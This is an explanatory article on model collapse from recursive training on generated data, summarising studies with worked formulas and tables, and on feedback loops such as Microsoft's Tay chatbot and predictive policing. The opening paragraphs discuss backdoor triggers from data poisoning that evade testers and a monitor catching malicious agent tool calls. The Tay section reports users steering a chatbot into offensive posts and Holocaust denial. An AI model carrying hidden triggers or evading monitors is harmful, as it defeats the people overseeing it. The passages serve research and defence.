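Specialized backdoor tests try to reconstruct the trigger or look for unusual patterns inside the model. Backdoors can be hard to find because they can respond to a very specific trigger. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models usually behaved normally when the prompt contained a phrase that only resembled the trigger, so a tester could try a phrase close to the real one and still see nothing wrong.

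Hu and colleagues therefore think it is more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands. *SilentCall* reports a monitor that caught every malicious tool call in a test of 10,007 calls, with false alarms on 1.73 percent of harmless ones. An agent that made 1,000 harmless calls a day would set off about 17 false alarms, which a small team could review. Such a monitor can't stop a model that only gives bad advice. To catch bad advice, the medical study checked a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. This method can confirm only the relationships that somebody has already entered.

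## Why does a model trained on its own output lose information?

A model trained on its own output loses information mainly because a limited sample leaves out some rare cases by chance, as Gal explained. These losses add up over many rounds of training.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which generated data pollutes the next generation's training set, so that later models learn a distorted version of reality. In early collapse, a model starts to lose information about the tails of the original data distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

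### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues consider finite sampling the main source of error. A language model can produce an enormous number of sentences, but the next model's training set contains only some of them. This error would vanish if the training set were infinitely large.

More data doesn't fix limited expressiveness. Suppose a collection contains short headlines and long legal clauses, and a model can describe sentence lengths only with a single bell curve. The curve will peak between the two groups, at a length that hardly any real sentence has. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the next model can copy a single bell curve perfectly.

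The remaining source is imperfect learning. Even with plenty of data and a large enough network, training may not find the best parameters, for example because engineers chose an unsuitable measure of error.

These errors can make one another worse. A more powerful network might smooth out the noise in a small sample, but it might also memorize it. If the network assigns a high probability to something that never occurred in its training data, it will generate it, and the next model will learn it as if it were real.

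### A greeting that disappears

Suppose a translation service has to render "hello" in German, and 1 percent of its real examples use *Moin*, a northern greeting. A very simple model counts how often each greeting occurs and reproduces those frequencies. It generates 100 greetings, and the next model learns from these alone. The chance that none of them is *Moin* is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If that happens, the next model gives *Moin* a probability of zero. It never generates the greeting, so no later model can learn it.

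*Moin* can also become more common by chance. It has about a 26 percent chance of appearing at least twice among the 100 greetings, and its expected share stays at 1 percent. But if its share falls to zero, it can't recover. A share of 100 percent is also permanent, because no other greetings remain. Shumailov and colleagues show that one item eventually replaces all the others, and that each item's chance of doing so equals its original share. *Moin* therefore has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming the only greeting left. A model is in early collapse when it loses the rare greetings, and in late collapse when only one greeting remains.

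How long a rare word lasts depends mainly on how many times it occurred in the original text, as Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. For a word that makes up a very small share of the text, their result is roughly

chance of survival ≈ 1 − e^(−c × r)

Here *c* is the word's original count, and *r* is a number that depends on how many generations have passed. It is 1 after one generation, about 0.17 after ten and about 0.02 after a hundred. If every generation produces as much text as the original, the formula gives these chances that the word still exists:

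| Occurrences in the original text | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 86% |

Suresh and colleagues tested their theory on simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. The models learned from Wikipedia text and produced a million tokens in each generation, and their vocabulary shrank about as fast as the theory predicted. The researchers concluded that relatively frequent words might stay in the vocabulary for very many generations.

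Unlike a model that only counts phrases, a neural network may give some probability to a phrase that isn't in its training data, because it has learned similar ones. It might therefore occasionally produce a phrase that an earlier generation lost. But it might just as easily produce a greeting that no German has ever used, and nothing in its training data shows which of the missing greetings were once real.

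### A bell curve that narrows

The same kind of loss affects quantities as well as words. Suppose a model describes sentence lengths with a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, defined by its mean, which sets the center, and its variance, which sets the width. Each generation draws *n* lengths from the current curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those lengths most probable.

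The fitted mean is the average of the sample, and the sampled lengths lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean. The fitted variance is therefore a little too small, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After *t* generations,

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, of the original. A few runs in which the curve happens to widen pull this average up, and the median run keeps only about 13 percent of its variance.

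Statisticians often correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues proved that even with this correction, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1.

The variance tends to shrink because each generation multiplies it by a random factor. If it rises by 20 percent and then falls by 20 percent, it ends up at 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its original value. Over the long term, the variance shrinks in almost every run, while a tiny number of runs with enormous variance keep the average unchanged. With 100 samples per generation, the median run keeps about 36 percent of its variance after 100 generations, even with the correction.

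The mean also drifts. Each new sample shifts it slightly in a random direction, and nothing corrects these shifts, so the drift continues until no variance is left. The final model produces sentences of nearly the same length every time, and that length is probably wrong.

This process is slow when samples are large. Suresh and colleagues found that the number of generations needed for the variance to collapse grows roughly in proportion to *n*. With a million samples per generation, fitting by maximum likelihood would reduce the expected variance by only about 0.01 percent over 100 generations. Real text and images have far more features to estimate than a single bell curve, so a sample of the same size describes them less well. Finite samples still may not fully explain why some experiments showed clear damage within ten generations.

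### A language model and some jackrabbits

For their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, because repeatedly training models from scratch would have used too much energy. OPT-125m is about a fifth the size of the smallest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments.

The researchers first fine-tuned a model on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34, a large improvement. They then divided the collection into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block. These continuations formed an artificial dataset of the same size, which they used to fine-tune the next model. They ran each experiment five times with different random seeds.

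In one version, later generations trained only on generated text, with five passes through the data. Shumailov and colleagues report a loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which presumably means that perplexity rose by that much, since it started at 34. Later models would have scored between 54 and 62, worse than the first fine-tuned model but still much better than OPT-125m before fine-tuning.

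In the other version, each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, and training ran for ten passes instead of five. Performance fell only slightly. The original data probably helped, but the number of passes changed as well, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original data.

In later generations, more of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned a very high probability, as one would expect if rare cases were disappearing. But later generations also produced some text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled architectural history, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

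The jackrabbit output gives some support to BIML's idea of recursive pollution, because it shows errors building up while variety disappears. But the output is obvious nonsense, and the experiment didn't measure the fluent false statements that BIML was worried about.

The outputs contained many repeated phrases, so Shumailov and colleagues tested whether repetition was causing the collapse by penalizing the models for repeating themselves. The models then used less suitable words to avoid repetition, the next generations trained on this worse text, and perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment.

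### Faces, digits and the choice of good pictures

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues reported similar problems in image models in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (July 2023). MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. They call a sequence of models MAD if its expected distance from the real data grows with each generation, so the term covers loss of both quality and variety.

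The researchers trained each model from scratch. One sequence of models used StyleGAN2, an image generator, and began with 70,000 photographs of faces, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. Each later model learned from 70,000 images that the previous model generated. Another sequence used a diffusion model and 60,000 handwritten digits. The researchers measured quality by precision, roughly the share of generated images that closely resemble real ones, and variety by recall, roughly the share of real images that resemble something the model generates.

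Both measures fell when the researchers used the models' output without selecting from it. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the generated faces became stronger with each generation, perhaps because of how StyleGAN2 builds images. The digits were illegible by the tenth generation.

People usually publish only the generated images they think are good, and many image generators have a setting that improves quality by avoiding unusual results. Alemohammad and colleagues call this sampling bias and describe it with a number, λ, which runs from 1 (no bias) to 0 (only the model's most typical output). With a λ of 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits, quality was better than in the unbiased models, but variety fell even faster. At λ = 0.8, the digits stayed legible but converged towards a single version of each.

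The bell curve shows why this bias is so powerful. For a Gaussian model, λ multiplies the variance in each generation. With λ = 0.7, the expected variance after five generations is

0.7^5 ≈ 0.17

of the original, even with the corrected formula for variance. Finite samples alone, with *n* at 100 and maximum likelihood, would leave about 95 percent. Choosing good outputs seems a sensible precaution to anyone worried about errors, but it can remove variety much faster than chance does.

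Sampling bias may also have affected the *Nature* experiment. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with a five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step. This favors common wording, so some of the loss they observed may have come from the search method. Alemohammad and colleagues describe Shumailov and colleagues' work as free of sampling bias, but they based this on an earlier version of the paper.

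According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a language model that produces its own training exercises succeeds repeatedly on easy, common tasks but often fails to produce usable solutions to rare, difficult ones, so the next training set contains even more of the easy material. Researchers have observed this in models that handle both images and text, and call it a "Matthew effect", after the biblical line about the rich getting richer.

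### Where a sequence of diffusion models ends up

Theory published in 2026 separates the sources of error more precisely for diffusion models, which many image generators use. To train one, engineers add noise to real images, and a network learns how to remove it. To generate a picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, list four ways in which the result can differ from the training data:

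- The process stops slightly early, because the calculation becomes unstable just before the last noise disappears. A little noise stays in the picture.
- The network's estimates of how to remove noise are imperfect.
- The computer works in separate steps, while the ideal process is continuous.
- Pure noise is not quite the right starting point, although this error shrinks very quickly as the process gets longer.

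Khelifa and colleagues first assumed that only the early stopping remained. The models still drifted away from the real data, so perfect learning doesn't prevent collapse in their sense of the word. Their set-up is less extreme than the ones above, because each training set contains a share *f* of fresh real data and only the rest comes from the previous model. Every pass through a model smooths the data slightly by mixing in noise. The sequence approaches a final distribution that they could write down exactly:

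final distribution = f × S₁ + f(1 − f) × S₂ + f(1 − f)² × S₃ + …

S₁ is the real data after one round of smoothing, S₂ after two rounds, and so on. If half of each training set is fresh, half of the final output comes from data smoothed once, a quarter from data smoothed twice and an eighth from data smoothed three times. If only 10 percent is fresh, the output has been smoothed ten times on average. As the fresh share *f* approaches zero, the output approaches pure noise. For any share above zero, the models settle at a fixed distance from the real data, whereas the bell curve above keeps narrowing toward zero width.

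Smoothing damages fine structure, such as tails and separate peaks, more than it damages the mean and the overall spread. Suppose the data forms two clusters, centered at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Let the stopping time, which controls how much noise remains, be 0.5, as in one of the researchers' simulations. By their formula, the two peaks survive *j* rounds of smoothing only if

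j × 0.5 < ln(1 + 2² − 0.5²) ≈ 1.56

This allows three rounds. With *f* at 50 percent, 87.5 percent of the final output comes from data that still has two peaks, compared with 27 percent when *f* is 10 percent.

The result depends heavily on the stopping time. If it were 0.001, both peaks would survive more than 1,500 rounds, and early stopping would hardly matter. Khelifa and colleagues prove that the compounding disappears in the long run if engineers reduce the stopping time towards zero over the generations. But the proof assumes perfect learning, and the calculation becomes unstable when the stopping time is very short.

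Khelifa and colleagues also trained eight generations of models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with between 10 and 90 percent fresh data. The generated images lost fine detail, most quickly when there was little fresh data. Early stopping didn't cause this loss, because the noise it leaves behind adds meaningless fine detail to an image. They attribute the blurring to the trained network's own errors, which built up over the generations and which their main theory leaves out.

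Their other 2026 paper deals with learning errors directly. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, they show that fresh data gradually cancels old mistakes. An error made *m* generations ago contributes to the current distance from the real data with a weight of

(1 − f)^(2m)

If half the data is fresh, an error from five generations ago has a weight of about 0.1 percent. If only 10 percent is fresh, the weight is about 35 percent. This formula resembles the earlier one for recursive pollution, with (1 − f)² in place of *g*, but it describes a statistical distance between sets of images rather than a share of false statements. Any steady supply of fresh data keeps (1 − f)² below 1. The result assumes that learning errors are small and shrink over time. If they never fall below a certain level, the distance from the real data can't vanish.

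### What these set-ups assume

The experiments used small models and simple data: a language model with 125 million parameters, low-resolution faces, handwritten digits and small photographs. These results don't show how quickly a leading commercial model would degrade. Shumailov and colleagues say they could easily repeat their work with larger models trained from scratch, but they hadn't done so. They also acknowledge that their proofs mostly concern an unlimited number of generations, and that complete collapse may or may not occur within a few.

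A more important assumption is that each generation's data replaces the data before it. Shumailov and colleagues start with a general formula in which a training set can mix the newest model's output, the previous generation's data and the original data. For their proofs, they set the last two shares to zero. Their *Author Correction* (2025) explains that the article originally named the wrong shares, so a reader who followed it literally would have left out the newest model's output.

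Completely replacing human-made data with generated data is unusual. Alemohammad and colleagues call it a worst case that mostly reflects niche examples, such as training a model on its own best outputs. A 2024 review, *When AI Eats Itself*, also describes it as untypical of real applications. Replacement experiments still help show how information gets lost, but they are a poor basis for predicting how the next commercial model will behave. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that later researchers proposed remedying the loss by keeping some of the human-made data and adding generated data to it.

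Most of these experiments also follow a single line of models, each trained on the output of the one before. The public web contains the output of many models, along with pages that people wrote before any of those models existed. A greeting that one model has lost may survive in another model's output or on an old page. A translation service that retrains on its own output but keeps its original sentence pairs will still have *Moin* in its training data after any number of generations.

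## When does real data prevent model collapse?

Keeping the original real data in the training set stops errors from growing without limit, at least in simple models that researchers can analyse exactly. Later models generally also need a continuing supply of new real data to improve. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether collapse is inevitable, and much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the data and different definitions of collapse.

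### Replacing the data or adding to it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two training regimes. In the replace regime, each generation's data replaces the earlier data. In the accumulate regime, each generation's data is added to the earlier data, so the original examples stay in the training set.

Their mathematics uses linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Suppose the translation service wants to predict the length of a German sentence from features of the English one. The first model learns from real sentence pairs. It then predicts a length for each of the same English sentences, with some random variation added, and the next model learns from those predictions. The first model's expected squared error is

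e₁ = σ² × d / (T − d − 1)

Here σ² is the variance of the random variation, *d* is the number of features and *T* is the number of examples in a batch. After *n* generations, counting the first,

replace: error = e₁ × n

accumulate: error = e₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Under replacement, each model trains on a single noisy batch and adds its own error to the errors of earlier models. Under accumulation, the newest batch is only 1/n of the training set, so its noise moves the model 1/n as far and adds 1/n² as much squared error.

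The table below shows the formulas' results when the first model has an error of 0.1. It also includes two other cases in which the dataset grows by one batch per generation, one with only generated data and one with only real data.

| Generation | Replace | Only generated data, growing | Accumulate | Only real data, growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.155 | 0.01 |
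| 100 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.163 | 0.001 |

Elvis Dohmatob and two colleagues, who had earlier derived the formula for replacement, suggested the case in which the amount of generated data grows. The error then rises only logarithmically, but without limit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) found that simple models can avoid collapse if the amount of generated data grows faster than linearly with the number of generations. The amount needed soon becomes large. If it grew with the square of the generation number, the tenth model would need 100 times as much data as the first.

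By the tenth generation, the accumulated dataset is ten times its original size, yet the model is worse than the first one. Ten batches of real data would have cut the error by 90 percent. In this set-up, accumulation limits the harm from generated data, but the generated data still doesn't improve the model.

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, showed that the limit holds beyond linear regression, for a large family of standard statistical models. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, studied maximum likelihood, the method used for the bell curve above. They proved that under standard assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data falls towards zero. But they also constructed cases that violate those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast even though the original data stays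 in the training set.

### Stories, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of about 470 million tokens of simple stories for small children. Each generation wrote a new dataset of the same size, and a fresh model then trained either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals. When new stories replaced the old ones, models of every size got worse at predicting test stories, and by the eighth generation the largest was using words such as "possibilitant". When the stories accumulated, the models' errors stayed level or fell.

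Accumulation also gives later models more text and more training steps, which might explain the difference. The researchers therefore ran a control in which the dataset grew just as fast but contained only the previous model's stories. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so the original stories themselves seem to matter. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the original stories are not strictly real data. Stories at a kindergarten reading level probably also have fewer rare cases to lose than ordinary text.

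A diffusion model that generates the shapes of drug molecules gave similar results over eight generations. Under replacement, however, most of the damage came in the first generation trained on generated data, and later generations were only slightly worse. The steady growth in the regression formula therefore doesn't describe this model well.

Accumulation worked less well for faces. The researchers trained variational autoencoders, which compress images and learn to reconstruct them, on 200,000 celebrity photographs. Under replacement, the models eventually produced essentially one face. Under accumulation, the error still rose, though much more slowly. The models still varied major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment, with a different kind of model and a much smaller dataset,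 in which performance fell quickly even though the data accumulated. They left the discrepancy for later research.

### When more data stops helping

The main opposing result came from Dohmatob's group. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked what happens when a training set grows indefinitely but a fixed share of it is generated. For linear regression with many more examples than features, the error is roughly

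error ≈ σ² × d / N + s² × c²

*N* is the total number of examples, *s* is the share that is generated, and c² measures how far the generated answers are, on average, from the right ones. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error levels off. The researchers call this strong model collapse and say that as little as 1 percent of generated data can cause it.

Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 features. With 1 percent generated data, the error can't fall below 0.0001. The first term reaches that level at a million examples, after which more data helps less and less. With 10 percent generated data, the floor is 0.01, and the first term reaches it at 10,000 examples. Even a small share of generated data therefore limits how low the error can go, but because the limit depends on the square of the share, a developer with 1 percent might not notice it for a long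 time.

This result is compatible with the one for accumulation because the two papers make different assumptions about the errors in generated data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume random errors, which shrink when the first model learns from more real data. Dohmatob and colleagues keep c² fixed while the training set grows. For example, if a translation service always mistranslates an idiom, averaging a million more of its translations won't remove the mistake. In practice, generated data presumably contains both random and systematic errors.

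Their experiments support the formula better for images than for text. Small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits improved more slowly as the generated share rose, and eventually stopped improving. For text, the researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on mixtures of simple stories and the model's own imitations of them. Even moderate amounts of imitation delayed the improvement from extra data. The researchers expected the improvement to level off eventually, but this was an extrapolation. A language model, Mixtral, had again written the original stories, so neither side's story experiments used text written by people.

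Dohmatob and colleagues also examined two possible remedies. The first is to give generated examples less weight. When real data is plentiful and the generated data has a persistent error, the best weight is close to zero, so the developer might as well discard the generated data.

The other remedy is to mix real data with generated data, train a model, use it to generate better data, and repeat. If half the data is real each time, the initial error shrinks by a factor of four per round, and the final error is

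1 / (1 − 0.5²) ≈ 1.33

times what the same total amount of real data would give. With only 10 percent real data, the factor is about 5.3. More data then helps at the normal rate again, but the developer has to know which examples are real, and has to train many models. In an experiment with five rounds and half real data, this method still did worse than training on the real half alone. The formula predicts the opposite, since half as much data would double the error. Perhaps five rounds were too few, or the formula leaves something out.

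If the real share falls towards zero, the repeated mixing stops working, and the error grows with every round as it does under replacement.

### Eight meanings of model collapse

*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) identifies eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers on the subject. Three concern a model's average error on real data, which may rise catastrophically, rise at all, or grow without limit. Four concern the model's output, which may lose nearly all variety, drop or blend together whole groups of cases, lose its tail, or include things that could never have come from the real data. Under the eighth, a model collapses if additional data no longer improves it in the usual way.

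In the regression example, the increase in error from 0.1 to 0.155 is collapse if any increase counts, but not if the error has to grow without limit. It also looks like collapse to someone who expected ten times as much data to reduce the error to 0.01.

Researchers have disagreed about whether one published graph shows model collapse. In one of their face experiments, Alemohammad and colleagues kept the original photographs and added generated ones. A standard measure of the distance between real and generated images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues regarded this as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that adding generated data to the original data, rather than replacing it, avoids collapse.

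A single experiment can also show several kinds of damage with different causes. In the bell-curve example, the variance shrinks and the tails disappear, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit because the mean drifts. A measure of average error could therefore rise steadily without showing whether the tails had been lost.

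Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that total collapse would take a very long time. In the simplest replacement model, which copies the frequencies in its training data, the expected number of generations is proportional to the number of examples times the entropy, a measure of variety. With a quadrillion tokens of text, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed total collapse beginning. This is reassuring about the complete loss of variety, but much less so about rare words. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, a rare word lasts no longer in a larger collection unless it occurs more times there.

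### One real example in every round

The amount of real data needed to prevent collapse also depends heavily on how collapse is defined. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) studied exponential families, a class of simple distributions that includes the bell curve. They confirmed that maximum likelihood leads to collapse when all the data comes from the model, and found that one outside data point can prevent it, even with an enormous amount of generated data.

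*Physical Review Letters* published the study in May 2026. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported that a developer could avoid collapse by adding a single human-made data point to the training data. In the study's mathematics, however, one outside point is added in every round of training, and adding one only in the first round would not prevent collapse.

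The researchers' Poisson example shows how limited the protection is. The Poisson distribution describes counts, such as the number of complaints a translation service receives in a day. Suppose the true average is 8. If each model learns only from days that the previous model invented, the estimated average wanders until it hits zero, where it stays. One real day per round prevents this. But the estimate keeps wandering, and by the researchers' formula its long-run variance is

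variance = true average / (2 × real examples per round)

With one real day per round, the variance is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so an estimate of 6 or 10 would be normal. More generated days don't help. With 100 real days per round, the standard deviation falls to 0.2.

The correction is also slow. If each round uses 999 generated days and one real day, the estimate moves on average a thousandth of the way back towards the truth. Correcting half of an early mistake would take about 690 rounds.

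The outside point must also be representative. One simulation used ten tiny magnets that could point up or down, and always added an outside point with eight of the ten down. This prevented collapse, but it would pull the model towards that arrangement whatever the original data looked like.

Jangjoo and colleagues found that regularization, which steers a model towards prior expectations, can sometimes replace outside data. It worked for the magnets, but in the Poisson example the estimate still went to zero. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* linked the research to ChatGPT and self-driving cars, but the researchers caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes and may work quite differently.

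### How quickly new real data repairs the damage

In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' accumulate regime, no real data arrives after the first batch. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) studies a more hopeful case. Each round adds a batch in which a fixed share α is new real data and the rest comes from the latest model. The next model trains on all the batches so far, without labels showing which examples are real.

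They proved that the model then gets closer and closer to the true distribution. After *t* rounds, leaving aside a logarithmic factor when *p* and α are equal, its distance from the truth is at most

constant × t^(−min(p, α))

Here *p* describes how fast the model would learn from real data alone. A common value in simple statistics is 0.5, which means that four times as much data halves the error. If *p* is 0.5, a real share above 50 percent causes no slowdown in this sense. For smaller shares, halving the guaranteed error takes many more rounds:

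| New data that is real | Increase in the number of rounds needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | 4 times |
| 25% | 16 times |
| 10% | about 1,000 times |
| 5% | about 1 million times |

These figures come from an upper limit on the error, so a model might improve faster in practice. A model that already learns slowly also loses less. For example, if *p* is 0.1, any share of real data above 10 percent leaves the rate unchanged. Wang and colleagues report that experiments with images and text agreed with their theory. Still, a guarantee that requires a million times as many rounds is of little practical use to a company that trains one major model a year.

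The theorem guarantees only that the model approaches the distribution the real data comes from. If that data is permanently biased, the model approaches the biased distribution. A translation service whose real sentence pairs all come from legal documents won't learn casual speech from them, however many it collects. But if its developers gradually correct how they select the pairs, the model can recover from the early bias.

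Two other papers from 2026 conclude that the real share need not stay fixed. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) found in *From Collapse to Improvement* that training a simple next-token predictor can still recover the true distribution as the real share declines, if the sample sizes are suitable. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives an exact criterion for when repeated estimates of the mean and spread of a bell curve, in any number of dimensions, approach the truth. They do so with any fixed real share above zero, and even with a share that falls to zero slowly enough. The estimate of the mean improves more slowly as the share approaches zero, so more real data still helps over any realistic number of generations.

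Persistent errors still limit what new real data can repair, as early stopping does in Khelifa and colleagues' diffusion models.

A fixed supply of real data can also hide damage to rare cases. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators on small pictures of clothing, mixing new real pictures with the previous model's output in each round. They also tested the effect of random disturbances to the generated pictures. In one case, a classifier still recognized more than a fifth of the images as bags after six rounds, so counting bags alone would have revealed no problem, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. The disturbances can make the classifier label other items as bags while also making the generated bags less typical.

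### Which regime resembles training on the web?

These are the main results by regime, real share and measure of harm:

| Regime | Share of real data | Measure of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace (Gerstgrasser and colleagues) | None after the first generation | Average error | Grows in proportion to the number of generations |
| Accumulate, with no new real data (Gerstgrasser and colleagues) | Falls towards zero | Average error | Stays below 1.64 times the first model's error |
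| Growing dataset with a persistent error in the generated part (Dohmatob and colleagues) | Fixed | Benefit from more data | Improvement stops at a level set by the generated share |
| Replace, plus one outside example per round (Jangjoo and colleagues) | Close to zero | Complete loss of variety | Avoided in several simple models, but estimates keep wandering |
| Accumulate, with new real data (Wang and colleagues) | Fixed in each new batch | Distance from the true distribution | Approaches zero, very slowly if the share is small |
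| Repeated bell-curve estimation (*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*) | Fixed, or falling slowly enough | Distance from the true distribution | Approaches zero |
| New real data and the latest model's output in fixed amounts (Zhang and colleagues) | Fixed | Typical examples of a rare category | Can shrink while the category keeps its size |

Accumulation with new real data most closely resembles web-scale training, because old pages mostly stay available, people keep writing, and models add their own text. Schaeffer and colleagues list five conditions that they consider realistic for training large language models: more computing power, more data, better data, accumulation, and a falling share of real data. They acknowledge that other researchers might choose different conditions. Under these five, they expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error. They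 expect models to lose some rare cases, but they don't know how many. Schaeffer and coauthor Sanmi Koyejo also worked on the accumulation study, so this is not an independent assessment of it.

Developers also filter the data available online and train only on a part that fits their budget. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a simple version of this, in which all data accumulates but each model trains on a random sample. In experiments the error seemed to level off, but as of early 2025 nobody had proved that it must.

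Accumulation protects rare cases less when each model trains on only a sample of the archive. Suppose the archive contains ten equal batches, one real and nine generated, and each model trains on a tenth of it. A greeting that occurs only once, in the real batch, has a 10 percent chance of being in the next training set. If it occurs ten times in that batch, the chance of including it at least once is about 65 percent. A later training set can still include the greeting, because it stays in the archive, but any particular model may train without it.

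Researchers do not yet know how large the real share of new web text will be in the long run, or how much of the error in generated text is random and how much is persistent. The balance between random and persistent error largely determines whether the optimistic or the pessimistic formula applies. Newer models may make fewer mistakes than older ones, but the older models' text stays online. Most of the theorems concern average error or overall distance from the truth. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work that connected the other definitions of collapse, including the loss of tails, to the way data accumulates. For a translation service, the theory therefore offers some assurance about the average sentence but very little about rare expressions such as *Moin*.

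## Can a feedback loop spread an attack or a bias?

A feedback loop can spread a particular bias, preference or false claim from one model to the next, and sometimes strengthen it. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and small experiments. Unlike the loss of rare cases, such as a translation service losing the greeting *Moin*, this damage adds something new to the model, such as an insult or a stereotype, which somebody may have planted.

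### What Tay learned from its users

The usual example of users corrupting an online system is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft's research arm and Bing team launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets. Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016) that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologized two days after the launch.

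It is less clear how Tay learned. Its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. That suggests conversations changed its later behaviour, but it doesn't show whether they changed the model's parameters or only a store of phrases. Tay posted many of its worst tweets because users told it to repeat what they said, which a model can do without further training. Outsiders never found out whether Microsoft had built in this ability or Tay had picked it up.

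Other tweets are harder to explain that way. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Tay may have learned this from users that day or from its original training data. The incident therefore shows that hostile users can control what a chatbot publishes. It is weaker evidence for the usual account, that they changed what the model had learned.

Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. A week later, the company accidentally put Tay back online during a test, and Tay began tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. These tweets mentioned Tay's own username, so it may have been replying to itself. If so, its output was returning as input, creating a feedback loop without an attacker or any training.

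### Patrols that find what they look for

Direct loops, in which a model influences the selection of its own training data, can spread a bias too. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed one in software that directs police patrols.

One model of predictive policing uses an urn of red and black balls, which stand for recorded crimes in two areas. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour, so crimes in the other area go unrecorded. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

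Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with ten balls of each colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, but at a random level. Only its average, 50 percent, reflects the true rates, and a single city gets a single draw. Now suppose someone adds ten fabricated red records at the start. Red begins with 20 balls out of 30, and the average long-run share is two-thirds, however many real crimes the police go on to record. Without the feedback, new records would come equally from both areas, and after 970 of them the red share would be down to

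(20 + 485) / 1,000 = 50.5%

The loop thus preserves a lie that ordinary data would dilute.

In the urn model, if the crime rates differ at all, every patrol eventually goes to the area with more crime. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10 and 11 percent. But starting from 100 balls of each colour and leaving chance aside, the area with the 11 percent rate would still have only about 72 percent of the balls after 90,000 years of daily patrols.

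Larger differences and shorter memories speed this up. For a more realistic run, the researchers used data that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had prepared for Oakland, California. The urn started with 609 past incidents in one area and 379 in another. A patrol would find an estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day in the first area and 2.82 in the second. Each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. The first area should get 56.7 percent of patrols if they are allocated in proportion to crime.

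On the first day it gets 609/988, or 61.6 percent. The expected number of new records is 0.616 × 3.69 ≈ 2.27 from the first area and 0.384 × 2.82 ≈ 1.08 from the second, so about 68 percent of the new data comes from the first. This then affects the next day's patrols. Leaving chance aside, the model's rules give these results:

| Time | Share of patrols in the first area |
|---|---|
| Start | 62% |
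| 100 days | 64% |
| 1 year | 76% |
| 1,000 days | 94% |

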